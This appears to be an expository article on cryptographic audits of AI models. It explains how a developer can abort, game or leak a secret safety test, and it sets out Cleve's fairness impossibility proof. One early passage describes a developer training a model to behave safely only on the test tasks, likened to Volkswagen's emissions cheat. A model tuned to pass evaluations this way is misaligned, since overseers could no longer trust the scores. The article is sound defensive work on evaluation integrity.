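# When a developer can halt a secure audit: selective abort, fairness and identifiable abort

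## What an encrypted audit is and where a developer can stop it

An encrypted audit is a test of an AI model in which the developer keeps the model secret from the evaluator and the evaluator keeps the test secret from the developer. Cryptography or specially protected hardware lets two sides that don't trust each other compute a score together, while each learns little beyond that score. It generally doesn't force either side to finish, so a developer can usually stop the run. If the developer stops late enough, it may know that its model failed while the evaluator knows nothing about the result.

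Suppose an evaluator holds 1,000 secret prompts, each written to draw a harmful reply from a chatbot. The developer's model answers all of them, a grading program marks each reply as harmful or harmless, and the model passes if at most 20 replies are harmful. The number of prompts is realistic, since *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons with 1,000 confidential prompts for each of 12 kinds of hazard. That benchmark scores a model by the percentage of its replies that break the rules. The limit of 20 is invented. AILuminate grades most models against a reference system and has no fixed pass mark of this kind.

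### Why neither side hands over its secret

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. According to *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), developers guard the weights because they cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, competitors could learn from them, and a stolen copy could be misused. Developers have even more reason to restrict versions without safety training, which are often the ones an evaluator most wants to test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which an outside evaluator received the weights of a leading proprietary model just to keep a benchmark secret.

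The evaluator worries that once the developer sees the prompts, they will end up in training data and the next score will measure memorization. This can happen by accident, but a developer could also do it on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer that trains its model to behave safely only on the tasks in the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognized the official emissions test from cues such as steering wheel position. Prompts about cyberattacks or weapons may also be dangerous in themselves.

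Current practice protects the developer much better than the evaluator. Outside testers usually send their prompts in plain text to an interface on the developer's servers. Some developers promise not to keep the prompts, but the evaluator cannot check this. That is why the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back the fully private one. Bucknall and colleagues call the general difficulty the mutual privacy problem.

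### How to run the test anyway

Secure computation, also known as multiparty computation or MPC, addresses the problem with arithmetic alone. One common technique splits every secret number into random-looking shares. If the developer wants to hide a weight of 7, and all sums are taken modulo 100, only the last two digits count. The developer picks a random number, 52, keeps it, and sends the evaluator 55, because 52 + 55 = 107, which leaves 7. The evaluator can't learn the weight from 55 alone, because every weight from 0 to 99 is equally compatible with it. The evaluator splits its prompts in the same way. To add two hidden numbers, each side adds its own shares. To multiply them, the two sides have to exchange messages (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). At the end, each side holds one share of the verdict, which neither can read until they swap shares, and one side has to send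 its share first.

An encrypted audit is slow because language models consist largely of multiplications. *FuseFSS* (2026), which presents a system for encrypted inference on two servers, uses models such as BERT-large, from 2018, in its experiments, and its security proof covers only parties that follow the rules. Protecting against parties that cheat takes longer. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), the modeled baseline takes 197 seconds over a local network, and 2,611 seconds over a wide-area one, to answer one query to GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021 that is far smaller than today's leading models. At one query per prompt, the 1,000-prompt test would take a little over two days on the local network and about a month on the wide-area one. The paper's own design adds a trusted hardware module and is 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the baseline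 on the local network, excluding the time to distribute keys.

A different tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. For an audit, the developer first publishes a commitment to its weights. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes a simple way to do this. The developer appends a random string to the weights, uses a hash function to turn the result into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. The commitment is "hiding", because nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint, and "binding", because the developer cannot later produce different weights that match it. The developer then runs the model and attaches a proof that the output came from the committed weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025)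 does this for a version of DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model.

Such a proof hides the model but fails to hide the test. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor learns nothing about the committed weights except that they produce the claimed score, but the test sequences are public. Bucknall and colleagues raise the same problem with two earlier zero-knowledge designs, which give the model's owner a full view of the audit. The developer also always knows the score first, because it has to compute the score to prove it.

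Enclaves, which are protected regions of a processor, currently seem the most practical option. Trask and colleagues, who have used one to test a Google DeepMind model, describe how they work. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer issues certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. It also signs a hash of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The developer and the evaluator each compare this hash with the one they expect before uploading their secrets, which are the developer's weights and the evaluator's prompts. The enclave then outputs the score and shuts down.

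This adds much less overhead than computing on shares. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on ordinary processors that cost 21.7 times as much as normal inference on a graphics chip and ran about 100 times slower, but they expect a version on suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their own set-up, on such a chip, below 5%. However, both parties have to trust the chip maker and the cloud provider not to collude, and the secrets stay safe only as long as nobody finds a flaw in the hardware. Also, only the party that launches the enclave can turn it off.

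### The ideal model

Cryptographers judge a protocol by comparing it with an imaginary ideal model, in which a perfectly honest third party, T, receives the weights from the developer and the prompts and grading program from the evaluator. T runs the test, announces "pass" or "fail" to both, and reveals nothing else. A real protocol counts as secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that would be impossible in the ideal model. Evans and colleagues prefer this definition to a list of forbidden outcomes because it is never obvious when such a list is complete.

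T tests whatever weights the developer submits, so a developer could submit an unusually cautious version of its model and sell a different one. Bucknall and colleagues think commercial pressure gives it a reason to. No secure computation will catch this by itself, since T would not catch it either. A commitment to the submitted weights helps if somebody later checks it against the model on sale. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, one enclave signs a record that ties the result to hashes of the model, test code and test data. A second enclave, which serves users, runs a model only if its hash matches.

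A security proof makes a separate assumption about how an attacker may behave. A semi-honest party follows every step of the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may send anything, or nothing. Since a semi-honest developer by definition never quits, a proof of semi-honest security, such as the one *FuseFSS* offers, does not cover what happens when a developer does. The term "malicious" does not require bad intent. It covers a developer that halts to hide a bad score and one that halts because its lawyers are worried, and the evaluator cannot tell either from a crashed server.

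The number of parties the attacker controls also matters. In an honest-majority setting, fewer than half of the parties are corrupt; any other setting is called dishonest-majority. An audit between one developer and one evaluator is always dishonest-majority, because one corrupt party out of two is already half. If the two sides split the work among three servers, with a standards body running the third, they would have an honest majority as long as no two of the three operators colluded. De Viti and colleagues point out that honest parties can be guaranteed their output only with an honest majority, and that most protocols provide a weaker guarantee called "security with abort".

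Evans and colleagues explain where that weaker promise comes from. When two parties exchange messages, one of them learns the result before the other, and if that party is malicious it can withhold the last message. T, as described above, leaves no room for this, because it informs both sides. So theorists change T. The new T gives the result to the corrupt party first and waits for one of two commands, "deliver" or "abort"; only after "deliver" does the honest party get the result. A protocol that matches this T is secure in the accepted sense of the word, although the developer can read "fail" and leave. (There are several grades of this guarantee, some stricter about who gets left without a result.)

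The modified T no longer guarantees *fairness*, the property that if a corrupt party learns the output, the honest parties do too. This is unrelated to fairness in debates about AI, which usually means that a system treats groups of people alike and is better called non-discrimination. The audit of a non-discriminatory hiring model could still be unfair in the cryptographic sense if the developer saw the score and the evaluator did not.

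### Four points at which the developer can stop

The developer's first chance to stop the audit comes before it commits to a model. It knows the terms of the test (1,000 prompts, a limit of 20, the general subject) and whatever its own testing has shown, but it has not seen the prompts. Where audits rest on voluntary agreements, as Bucknall and colleagues say they do, a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse without repercussion. The developer can also test several versions of the model in private and enter the one that does best.

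A developer can often predict the result fairly well by testing privately. MLCommons draws AILuminate's practice prompts and its secret official prompts at random from the same pool, and provides the full practice set on request. Suppose the developer in the example has 1,000 such practice prompts. If its model gives 12 harmful replies to them, it has roughly a 92% chance of passing the secret test. With 20 harmful replies the chance is about even, and with 30 it is about 8%. (These figures assume that the replies are independent and that the developer started with no view about the model's harmful rate.) So the developer learns much from the encrypted run only when its model is near the limit. If the model is well above or below the limit, the developer already has a good idea of the result before the run starts.

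Real forecasts would probably be less accurate than these. A developer that has tuned its model on the practice prompts will score better on them than on the secret ones. Grading also adds noise. Ghosh and colleagues regard errors by the automatic grader as the largest source of uncertainty they have observed in AILuminate's scores, and MLCommons keeps the grader's exact composition confidential, so a developer cannot reproduce it.

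The developer's second opportunity to stop comes after commitment but before any result exists. It can no longer swap in a safer version without breaking the commitment. If the protocol hides the prompts properly, the developer has also learned nothing new about its model's performance, so a halt here may reflect an earlier forecast, a change of mind or an equipment fault, but not the score on the secret prompts. A developer that hosts the enclave can halt the audit at this stage by switching off the machine. Where the developer can see the prompts, as in the zero-knowledge designs, this stage hardly exists, because the developer can run the prompts in the ordinary way, count the harmful replies, and then decide whether to produce a proof.

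The modified T allows for the third point, when the developer has learned the result and the evaluator has not. In the version with shares, the evaluator has sent its share of the verdict and the developer is withholding its own. How much the developer knows depends on what the two sides agreed to compute. A count distinguishes 21 harmful replies from 400, which a bare "fail" does not, and a developer that has missed by one may well want to try again under another name. However, the developer need not learn anything at this stage. In Trask and colleagues' enclave procedure, the parties choose beforehand whether one or both of them will receive the result. If only the evaluator does, a developer that wants to stop the audit in time must rely on its own forecast of the result.

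Once the evaluator has the result, the developer can only try to keep it from everybody else. The developer also knows the score by then, unless the two sides agreed that only the evaluator would receive it, and even then a right to review the draft report would probably reveal it. Until publication, a confidentiality clause or such a right of review may give the developer a veto that no cryptographic protocol controls. Schnabl and colleagues shorten this period by sending the signed result to a public log once the test finishes. But their threat model excludes denial-of-service attacks, so the design doesn't protect against a host that cuts the power before the test finishes.

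## Definitions: from selective abort to guaranteed output

A developer's possible gain from stopping a run depends on which commands the trusted party T accepts. Cryptographers have defined several versions of T, including the one that waits for "deliver" or "abort", and each version fixes a security level. At every level, a corrupt party may still enter a false input or refuse to take part.

### What each version of T allows

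Under selective abort, the corrupt parties see their output and then tell T which honest parties may have theirs. The other honest parties get only a failure notice. *Secure Multi-Party Computation without Agreement* (Goldwasser and Lindell, 2005) introduced this level as a mild weakening of earlier definitions. It still protects everyone's secrets, and any output that reaches an honest party is still correct. A corrupt developer can keep an evaluator from getting a score, but cannot make the evaluator accept a false score for the weights the developer entered.

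Under unanimous abort, the corrupt parties again see their output first, but they must choose whether every honest party gets its output or none does. Goldwasser and Lindell use "with abort" for selective abort, but *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* (Cohen and Lindell, 2017) uses it for unanimous abort.

Under identifiable abort, corrupt parties that stop the run must give T the name of one of their own, and T passes the name to all the honest parties. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*, define T so that it ignores the abort command if the named party is honest, so nobody can frame an honest party. But the corrupt parties choose which of them to name, so a developer that secretly controls one of several evaluators could have that evaluator named instead of itself.

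Publicly identifiable abort also lets outsiders identify a party at fault. In *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation*, Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues (2022) consider services such as elections and auctions, where many clients send secret inputs to a few servers. If the servers fail to produce a correct result, anyone should be able to identify at least one server at fault, even if all the servers are malicious. In *MPC with Publicly Identifiable Abort from Pseudorandomness and HE*, Rivinius describes the outcome as a list that everyone agrees on, with each party marked as "ok" or at fault.

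Under fairness, T obeys an abort command only before it has computed anything, in which case nobody gets any output, including the corrupt parties. With guaranteed output delivery, T doesn't accept abort commands. If a party sends nothing, or something unusable, T uses a default input that the parties chose beforehand and computes the result anyway.

Damgård, Ravi and colleagues set out how the security levels relate in *Minimizing Setup in Broadcast-Optimal Two Round MPC*. Guaranteed output delivery implies all the others, and all the others imply selective abort. Identifiable abort and fairness each imply unanimous abort, but neither implies the other. With identifiable abort alone, the developer can still get the score while the evaluators learn only that the developer caused the abort. Fairness prevents this, but on its own it allows a run to end without giving anyone the score and without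 identifying who caused the abort.

Cohen and Lindell give a simple way to build a protocol that is fair but doesn't guarantee output. They start with a protocol that does guarantee output and add an opening round in which every party must send "OK". Any party can abort the run by staying silent, but only in that round, before anyone has learned anything.

### One developer and one evaluator

Several of these levels are equivalent when only one party is honest. T can either give that party the output or withhold it, so selective and unanimous abort are the same. Identifiable abort adds nothing either, because the evaluator knows that it followed the protocol, so if the run ends early, the developer must have stopped. This inference assumes an idealized network in which messages between honest parties always arrive. On a real network, the evaluator knows only that the developer's message did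 not arrive.

The evaluator will find it hard to convince anyone else that the developer halted the audit. Suppose it tells a regulator that the developer stopped responding just before the verdict. The developer replies that it sent its last message, and that the evaluator discarded it because the verdict was a "pass". If the two sides used a private channel, the regulator can't tell which account is true. A digital signature could prove that the developer sent a message, but nothing in the evaluator's files can prove that it didn't.

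Publicly identifiable abort is therefore the level worth achieving in a two-party audit. Rivinius and colleagues require a strong form that holds even if every server is malicious, which suits a regulator that trusts neither side. Their protocol publishes data on a bulletin board that everyone can read, and they think a board like this is necessary because verifiers have to see the communication. If the developer's message is missing from the board at the deadline, everyone can see that it is missing, but they can't tell from the board whether the developer withheld it or its servers crashed.

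Fairness and guaranteed output delivery also coincide when there are only two parties. If the developer quits a fair run, it has learned nothing, and Cohen and Lindell point out that the honest party can then compute the result alone, using a default input for the developer. This substitute is reasonable for many computations but strange for an audit, because the evaluator gets the score of a default model instead of the one the developer sells. A careless default could even reward the developer for quitting. If the default model returns an empty reply to each of the 1,000 prompts, it produces no harmful replies and passes. The two sides would have to choose a default that fails, so guaranteed output would be equivalent to a rule that a developer who quits fails the audit.

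Such a rule would do little harm if the protocol were fair, since the developer would have to decide before seeing the score. But some two-party computations cannot be made fair. Raghuraman and Yang (2023), in *Just How Fair is an Unreactive World?*, trace this limit to a 1986 theorem by Richard Cleve, which rules out general fairness once half the parties may be corrupt.

Goldwasser and Lindell describe partial fairness, which is possible against any number of corrupt parties. The protocol singles out one party. The run is fair to everyone if that party is honest, but if it is corrupt, it sees the result first and can keep it from the others. An audit could single out the evaluator, which would prevent the developer from seeing a failing result and aborting before the evaluator learns it. A corrupt evaluator could then learn the score and withhold it from the developer, but that seems a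 lesser worry in a test meant to inform the evaluator.

### Several evaluators and the need to agree

Suppose three evaluators, A, B and C, each bring secret prompts. T computes a separate verdict for each evaluator and shows the developer all three, which are "pass", "pass" and "fail". Under selective abort, the developer can release the two passes and leave C with an abort notice, so the public hears of two good results and a technical fault. Under unanimous abort, the developer must release all three verdicts or none. The difference would matter less if T pooled the prompts and gave everyone the same verdict, because A could tell C the result. Even then, C couldn't verify what A said, and a confidentiality clause might stop A from speaking.

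Despite its weaknesses, selective abort is appealing because it doesn't require the honest parties to agree on anything, and reaching agreement takes considerable work. Most multiparty protocols assume a broadcast channel, on which all honest parties receive the same message even if the sender is corrupt. Private channels between pairs of parties don't guarantee this, since a developer could send one commitment to A and a different one to B.

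Goldwasser and Lindell replace the broadcast channel with two rounds of ordinary messages. The sender sends its value to everyone, and everyone forwards what they received to everyone else. A party accepts the value if all the copies it received match, and otherwise stops. This prevents two honest parties from accepting different values, although one may accept while the other stops.

A party cannot tell from the echo whom to blame. Suppose the developer sends B the number 5, and A then tells B that the developer sent A the number 7. Either the developer did send A 7 or A is lying, and B receives the same messages in both cases. If A is lying, it can also send the developer a truthful echo, and the developer will carry on unaware that B has stopped.

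With this substitution, Goldwasser and Lindell convert any protocol that has unanimous abort over a broadcast channel into one that has selective abort over private lines. The conversion works for any number of corrupt parties and increases the number of rounds by only a constant factor. It refuted the folklore belief that meaningful secure computation needs broadcast once a third or more of the parties may be corrupt. They conclude that privacy, correctness and independent inputs belong at the center of the definition, and that agreement on whether the run succeeded is an extra. That is a sensible way to organize the theory, but in a public audit, whether the run succeeded is one of the main things people want to know.

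Goldwasser and Lindell report that Fitzi and colleagues achieved unanimous abort without a broadcast channel, again for any number of corrupt parties. They add that the parties can first run a selective-abort protocol and then agree on whether everybody received output, which adds roughly as many rounds as there are corrupt parties.

Naming the culprit is harder. Cohen and Lindell prove that, without broadcast, identifiable abort is impossible in general once a third or more of the parties may be corrupt. If it were possible, the parties could use it to set up a directory of everyone's public signature keys, expelling the named party and trying again whenever the set-up aborted. Signatures would then settle disputes like the one between A and the developer, because A could not show a 7 without the developer's signature on it. The parties could therefore broadcast reliably. But earlier work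 had shown that parties who start with only private lines cannot achieve broadcast against that many corrupt parties, so identifiable abort must be impossible too.

The proof also shows that parties who start with a trustworthy key directory can avoid this limit and broadcast no matter how many of them are corrupt. A developer and a few known evaluators could exchange keys at a meeting, so the impossibility should matter little to them. Cohen, Haitner and colleagues (2018) note in *Characterization of Secure Multiparty Computation Without Broadcast* that a broadcast channel makes no difference when there are only two parties.

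Damgård and colleagues propose an intermediate level, selective identifiable abort, in which each honest party that gets no output identifies a corrupt party, but different honest parties may identify different ones. This can still be useful over several runs if most parties are honest. Suppose a developer faces four evaluators, and at most two of the five parties are corrupt. Honest parties never accuse each other, so at most two parties can accuse an honest one. If three evaluators accuse the developer, even in different runs, it must be corrupt.

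### When fairness yields guaranteed output

The table gives the share of parties that can be corrupt while a protocol still works for every function. It applies to three or more parties under standard cryptographic assumptions. "Without broadcast" means that the parties have private lines but no key directory. The limits come from results proved or reported by Goldwasser and Lindell and by Cohen and Lindell.

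| Level | With broadcast | Without broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Selective abort | Any number short of all | Any number short of all |
| Unanimous abort | Any number short of all | Any number short of all |
| Identifiable abort | Any number short of all | Fewer than a third |
| Fairness | Fewer than half | Fewer than half |
| Guaranteed output delivery | Fewer than half | Fewer than a third |

With broadcast, identifiable abort takes only four rounds, as Ciampi, Ravi and colleagues show in *Round-Optimal Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*. Guaranteed output weakens privacy, as Rivinius and colleagues note, and the table does not show this. To finish after the developer has left, the honest parties must hold enough shares between them to complete the computation without it. In a run with a developer and four evaluators, where any three parties can complete the computation, the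 audit survives two dropouts, but three colluding evaluators could reconstruct the weights.

Cohen and Lindell show that fairness and guaranteed output are different properties, though researchers had often treated them as the same. They also show that a fair protocol with identifiable abort can be converted into one that guarantees output. If a run aborts, the other parties identify a corrupt party, replace its input with a default and start again without it. With at most *t* corrupt parties, they need at most *t* + 1 attempts. The repeats are safe because nobody learns anything from a fair run that aborts.

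Without fairness, expelling the culprit and starting again is risky. A developer could see that its model failed, let an evaluator it controls take the blame, and enter the second run with a more cautious model. Rivinius and colleagues raise a similar worry about auctions, where a cheater could use what it saw in an aborted round to adapt its strategy. A commitment to the model before the first run would stop the developer from switching. Expulsion also works only for evaluators, because without the developer there is no model to test.

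If the parties have a broadcast channel, Cohen and Lindell show how to turn any fair protocol into one that also identifies a cheater, and hence into one that guarantees output. Each party has to prove in zero knowledge that its messages follow from its input and the protocol's rules, and a failed or missing proof identifies the party responsible. When the honest parties catch someone, they record who it was and continue to the end, because a corrupt party may already have its output by then, and stopping would deprive the honest parties of theirs.

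Without broadcast, the conversion can fail. Suppose three evaluators each hold a private "pass" or "fail" and want to compute the majority verdict, and one of them may be corrupt. They can do this fairly, but they cannot guarantee the output, because a guaranteed majority vote would let them build a broadcast channel, which is impossible over private lines when one of three parties may be corrupt. To broadcast a bit, the sender would send it to the other two, all three would enter it into the majority computation, and the output would be the broadcast message. A single corrupt receiver could not outvote the two honest parties. A corrupt sender could send the two receivers different bits, but both would still get the same output.

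Cohen and Lindell find an exception for functions in which any single party can force one particular output. If a fair run aborts, the honest parties adopt that output. A corrupt party gains nothing by causing the abort, because it could have forced the same output by choosing its input. Cohen and colleagues later showed that, without broadcast, three parties, one of whom may be corrupt, can guarantee output only for functions in this class.

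Audit rules could fit the exception if they let any evaluator veto the model and let the developer concede, so that each party alone can force a "fail". With a fair protocol, the parties can then record every aborted run as a "fail" without giving anyone a new power. If evaluators have no veto, recording aborted runs this way is dangerous, because a hostile evaluator could fail a good model by aborting the run.

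### Selective failure: when the breakdown leaks the test

In a selective failure attack, a corrupt party makes the run break down only if an honest party's secret has a certain value, and then watches whether it does. This differs from selective abort, and no version of T allows it, because T lets corrupt parties decide whether to stop based only on their own inputs and outputs. A protocol open to this attack therefore does not meet even the weakest level of security.

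The classic case involves garbled circuits, a technique for two-party computation. In an audit, the developer would write the whole test as a circuit of logic gates. For each wire it picks two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and it encrypts every gate so that the keys on the incoming wires unlock only the right key on the outgoing wire. The evaluator gets one key for each bit of its prompts by oblivious transfer, in which the developer offers both keys for a bit and the evaluator takes one. The developer doesn't learn which key the evaluator took, and the evaluator learns nothing about the other key. The evaluator then works through the circuit gate by gate until it reaches the verdict.

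In *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation*, Lindell and Pinkas describe how the party that builds the circuit can cheat. Suppose the developer follows every rule except that, for the first bit of the test, it offers an invalid key for 0. If the bit is 1, the evaluator takes the valid key and notices nothing. If the bit is 0, the evaluator can't decrypt the gates that depend on it and has to stop, which tells the developer that the bit is 0. Any complaint from the evaluator would confirm this. Inspecting the circuit would not reveal the cheating, because the circuit is correct and only the key is invalid. Because the honest party is the one that halts, an observer who saw only that the evaluator stopped would blame the wrong party.

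Stopping when the evaluator detects cheating can create the same leak. To let the evaluator catch bad circuits, the developer sends many copies, and the evaluator opens a random half for inspection and runs the rest. Suppose the evaluator stops whenever the remaining copies give different results. The developer can then include one bad copy that flips the verdict if the first bit of the test is 1. That copy has an even chance of escaping inspection, and if it does, whether the evaluator stops reveals the bit. Lindell and Pinkas therefore have the evaluator take the majority result and continue, even when it knows the developer has cheated.

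Their defense against bad keys is to split each secret bit into *s* random bits that add up to it, ignoring carries (the "exclusive or"). The developer can still spoil a key for one of the new bits, but that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the original was, so a failure reveals nothing about the original. To make failure depend on the original bit, the developer must spoil a key for all *s* new bits, and then the run almost always fails whatever the original was. The chance of failure differs between an original 0 and an original 1 by at most 2^(1−*s*), or about one in 550 billion when *s* = 40.

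Without such a defense, whether a run fails can reveal at most one bit, so the pattern of failures over twenty runs on the same prompts can reveal at most 20 bits. To get all 20, the developer has to target a new bit each time, each bit has to be equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the runs have to continue whatever happens. If the audit ends with the first successful run, the developer learns only about two bits on average. If the protocol gives the developer the result first, the developer can prolong the series by aborting runs that would have succeeded and asking for another try.

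In principle, a bad circuit could reveal the answer to a question about the prompts rather than a raw bit of their text. For example, it could flip the verdict if any prompt mentions nerve agents. Twenty such answers would give the developer a useful outline of the test, even though 20 bits are very little compared with the text of 1,000 prompts.

A protocol that prevents selective failure can still leak at this rate if the developer can stop after seeing the verdict. The developer could enter a model that gives harmful replies to prompts about nerve agents and harmless replies to everything else. "Fail" would then mean that more than 20 of the prompts concern nerve agents. The developer reads the verdict, halts before the evaluator sees it, blames a technical fault, and enters a model built around another subject in the next run. Twenty halted runs again reveal up to 20 bits, and the modified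 T permits every step. Requiring the developer to commit to one model for all repeats would block this particular trick. Using fresh prompts for each repeat would make the earlier answers less useful, though the developer could still learn about the pool the evaluator draws from.

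## Proofs: why fairness fails without an honest majority

The theorem that rules out general fairness is about coin tossing, a much simpler task than an audit. Two parties want to exchange messages and end up with the same random bit, without either being able to influence it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that one of them can always influence the bit a little just by quitting early.

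If two parties could compute every function fairly, they could also toss a coin fairly. Each would enter a random bit, and T would return the exclusive or of the two, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If one party chooses its bit at random, the result is random whatever the other party enters. So if no protocol can toss a coin fairly, none can compute the exclusive or fairly either, as *Foundations of Secure Computation* (Asharov, 2014) explains.

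### What the theorem states

Suppose the developer picks a random bit and publishes a commitment to it. The evaluator replies with its own random bit, the developer opens the commitment, and the result is the exclusive or of the two bits. The developer knows the result before opening the commitment, so if it wants a 1 and the result would be 0, it can halt. If the evaluator then tosses a coin by itself to replace the missing result, the developer gets its 1 with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. A fixed fallback is no better, because if the evaluator records a 0 after every halt, a developer that wants a 0 can always get one by halting when the result would be 1.

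A bit's bias is the probability of its more likely value minus 1/2, so the bias here is 1/4. Moran, Naor and Segev note in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that tosses of this kind, which go back to Manuel Blum, are unbiased only if nobody quits.

Cleve's theorem covers every protocol with *r* rounds, where a round consists of one message in each direction. Suppose that the two output bits agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε when both parties are honest. Then at least one party has a quitting strategy that gives the other's output a bias of at least ε/(4*r* + 1). The agreement condition is weak, since two people who toss separate coins already agree half the time and the theorem applies to any fixed improvement on that.

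### How the proof works

At every point in a run, each party has a fallback, which is the bit it would output if the other party sent nothing more. The developer sends the first message in each of the *r* rounds. Let *v*ᵢ be the evaluator's fallback after it has received *i* messages, so *v*₀ is its fallback at the start. Let *d*ᵢ be the developer's fallback after it has received *i* − 1 messages, so *d*₁ is its fallback at the start. If neither party quits, the evaluator outputs *v*ᵣ and the developer outputs *d*ᵣ₊₁.

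The fallbacks are independent at the start, because the parties have not communicated, and at the end they agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Any increase in agreement must come from the 2*r* messages in between. Cleve shows that whenever a message makes the fallbacks agree more often, the sender can gain an advantage by sending that message only when the sender expects an outcome it prefers.

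Take the developer's message in round *i*. A developer that wants the evaluator to output 0 follows the protocol up to that point and computes its own fallback *dᵢ*. If *dᵢ* is 0, it sends the message and then quits, which leaves the evaluator with *vᵢ*. If *dᵢ* is 1, it quits without sending, which leaves the evaluator with *vᵢ*₋₁. The bias toward 0 is

P(*dᵢ* = 0 and *vᵢ* = 0) + P(*dᵢ* = 1 and *vᵢ*₋₁ = 0) − 1/2.

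A developer that wants a 1 does the reverse, and its bias toward 1 is

P(*dᵢ* = 1 and *vᵢ* = 1) + P(*dᵢ* = 0 and *vᵢ*₋₁ = 1) − 1/2.

Now add the two. The terms with *vᵢ* give the probability that *dᵢ* and *vᵢ* agree, and the terms with *vᵢ*₋₁ give the probability that *dᵢ* and *vᵢ*₋₁ differ. The sum is therefore

P(*dᵢ* = *vᵢ*) − P(*dᵢ* = *vᵢ*₋₁),

which is exactly how much the message raised the agreement.

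The evaluator has the same pair of strategies for each of its messages, which makes 4*r* strategies in total. When we add their biases, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the agreement at the end minus the agreement at the start.

One more strategy covers parties that agree from the start. If both always fall back on 1, for example, no message raises the agreement and the 4*r* strategies achieve nothing. But then the evaluator's fallback is lopsided, and the developer can exploit this by quitting before its first message. If the likelier value of *v*₀ has probability *m*, this strategy has a bias of *m* − 1/2. Since *d*₁ and *v*₀ are independent, they agree with probability at most *m*. The sum over all 4*r* + 1 strategies is therefore at least

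(1/2 + ε − *m*) + (*m* − 1/2) = ε,

and at least one strategy must do as well as the average, ε/(4*r* + 1).

With 100 rounds and perfect agreement (ε = 1/2), there are 401 strategies, and the best has a bias of at least 0.5/401, or about 0.00125. A coin that should come up heads half the time would do so about 50.125% of the time. Few people would care about that, and Cleve thinks this weak level of security is enough for many applications. But cryptographers usually want an attacker's advantage to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of the security parameter, a number such as the key length. Here it can shrink no faster than in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. Getting the bias below one in a trillion would take at least 125 billion rounds.

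The attack needs no unusual computing power. As Moran and colleagues point out, the attacker only has to run the honest program and decide when to stop, so neither stronger encryption nor stronger hardness assumptions can prevent it. The proof doesn't establish which party can cheat, so it is consistent with Goldwasser and Lindell's protocols that let only one chosen party gain from quitting.

### More than two parties

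Cleve extends the theorem to larger groups by splitting the group in half and having one imaginary party run all the members of each half. This turns any protocol for the group into a two-party protocol, so one half has a quitting strategy against the other. The members of the corrupt half need a private way to coordinate, but the argument works whether the group uses private lines, a broadcast channel or both.

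The guaranteed bias is smaller, because one round for the group may become many rounds between the two halves. With *r* rounds, *s* parties and *c* channels, the bound is ε/(4*rsc* + 1). Suppose a developer and three evaluators toss a coin over a single broadcast channel in 100 rounds, with perfect agreement. Either the developer and one evaluator, or the other two evaluators, can then bias an honest party's coin by at least 0.5/1,601, or about 0.0003. When fewer than half of the parties are corrupt, protocols that Cleve cites make the bias negligible, so one half is the exact threshold.

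### Coin tosses that come close to the limit

A protocol can keep the bias small by limiting how much any one message affects the result. In the simple toss above, the final message alone raises the agreement from 1/2 to 1. Cleve describes a protocol that runs *r* small tosses and takes the majority. One party, say the developer, encrypts *r* random bits under *r* separate keys and sends them all. In each round, the evaluator sends a random bit, the developer reveals one key, and the exclusive or of the two bits counts as one vote. If the developer stops, the evaluator fills in the missing bits at random.

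Quitting changes the balance of votes by at most one, so it matters only if the vote is nearly tied, which happens with probability of order 1/√*r*. With 101 rounds, a developer that quits at the first vote against it gets the result it wants about 54% of the time. This bias of roughly 0.04 is about thirty times the lower bound.

For more than twenty years, nobody knew whether this gap could be closed. According to Moran and colleagues, a result by Cleve and Impagliazzo suggested that it couldn't. An attacker with unlimited computing power can bias any protocol by at least order 1/√*r*, even if the attacker breaks the rules only by quitting. The same limit applies to any protocol whose security depends on commitments used only as sealed boxes.

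Moran and colleagues closed the gap with oblivious transfer and a hidden round. In their simplified version, a trusted dealer secretly picks a round *i*\* at random from 1 to *r*. In every earlier round, each party receives an independent random bit. From round *i*\* on, both receive the same bit, which is the result of the coin toss. If one party quits, the other outputs the last bit it received.

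A party that quits before *i*\* has learned nothing about the real coin. If it quits after *i*\*, the other party already has the coin. Quitting helps only in round *i*\*, and only for the party that gets its bit first in each round. That party cannot recognize the round, since a real coin looks like a decoy, so it quits in that round with probability at most 1/*r*. Even then, the other party's last decoy matches the real coin half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2*r*).

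The parties can replace the dealer with an ordinary protocol that is secure with abort. This protocol gives each party random-looking shares of all the bits, and in each round the parties swap the shares for that round. If a party quits during the dealing stage, it has learned nothing, and the other tosses its own coin. Authentication tags expose any altered share, and altering a share counts as quitting. The full version also chooses at random which party gets the real coin first, which roughly halves the bias to 1/(4*r* − *c*) for some constant *c*. This is about twice Cleve's bound of 1/(8*r* + 2) for perfect agreement.

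### Functions that can be fair anyway

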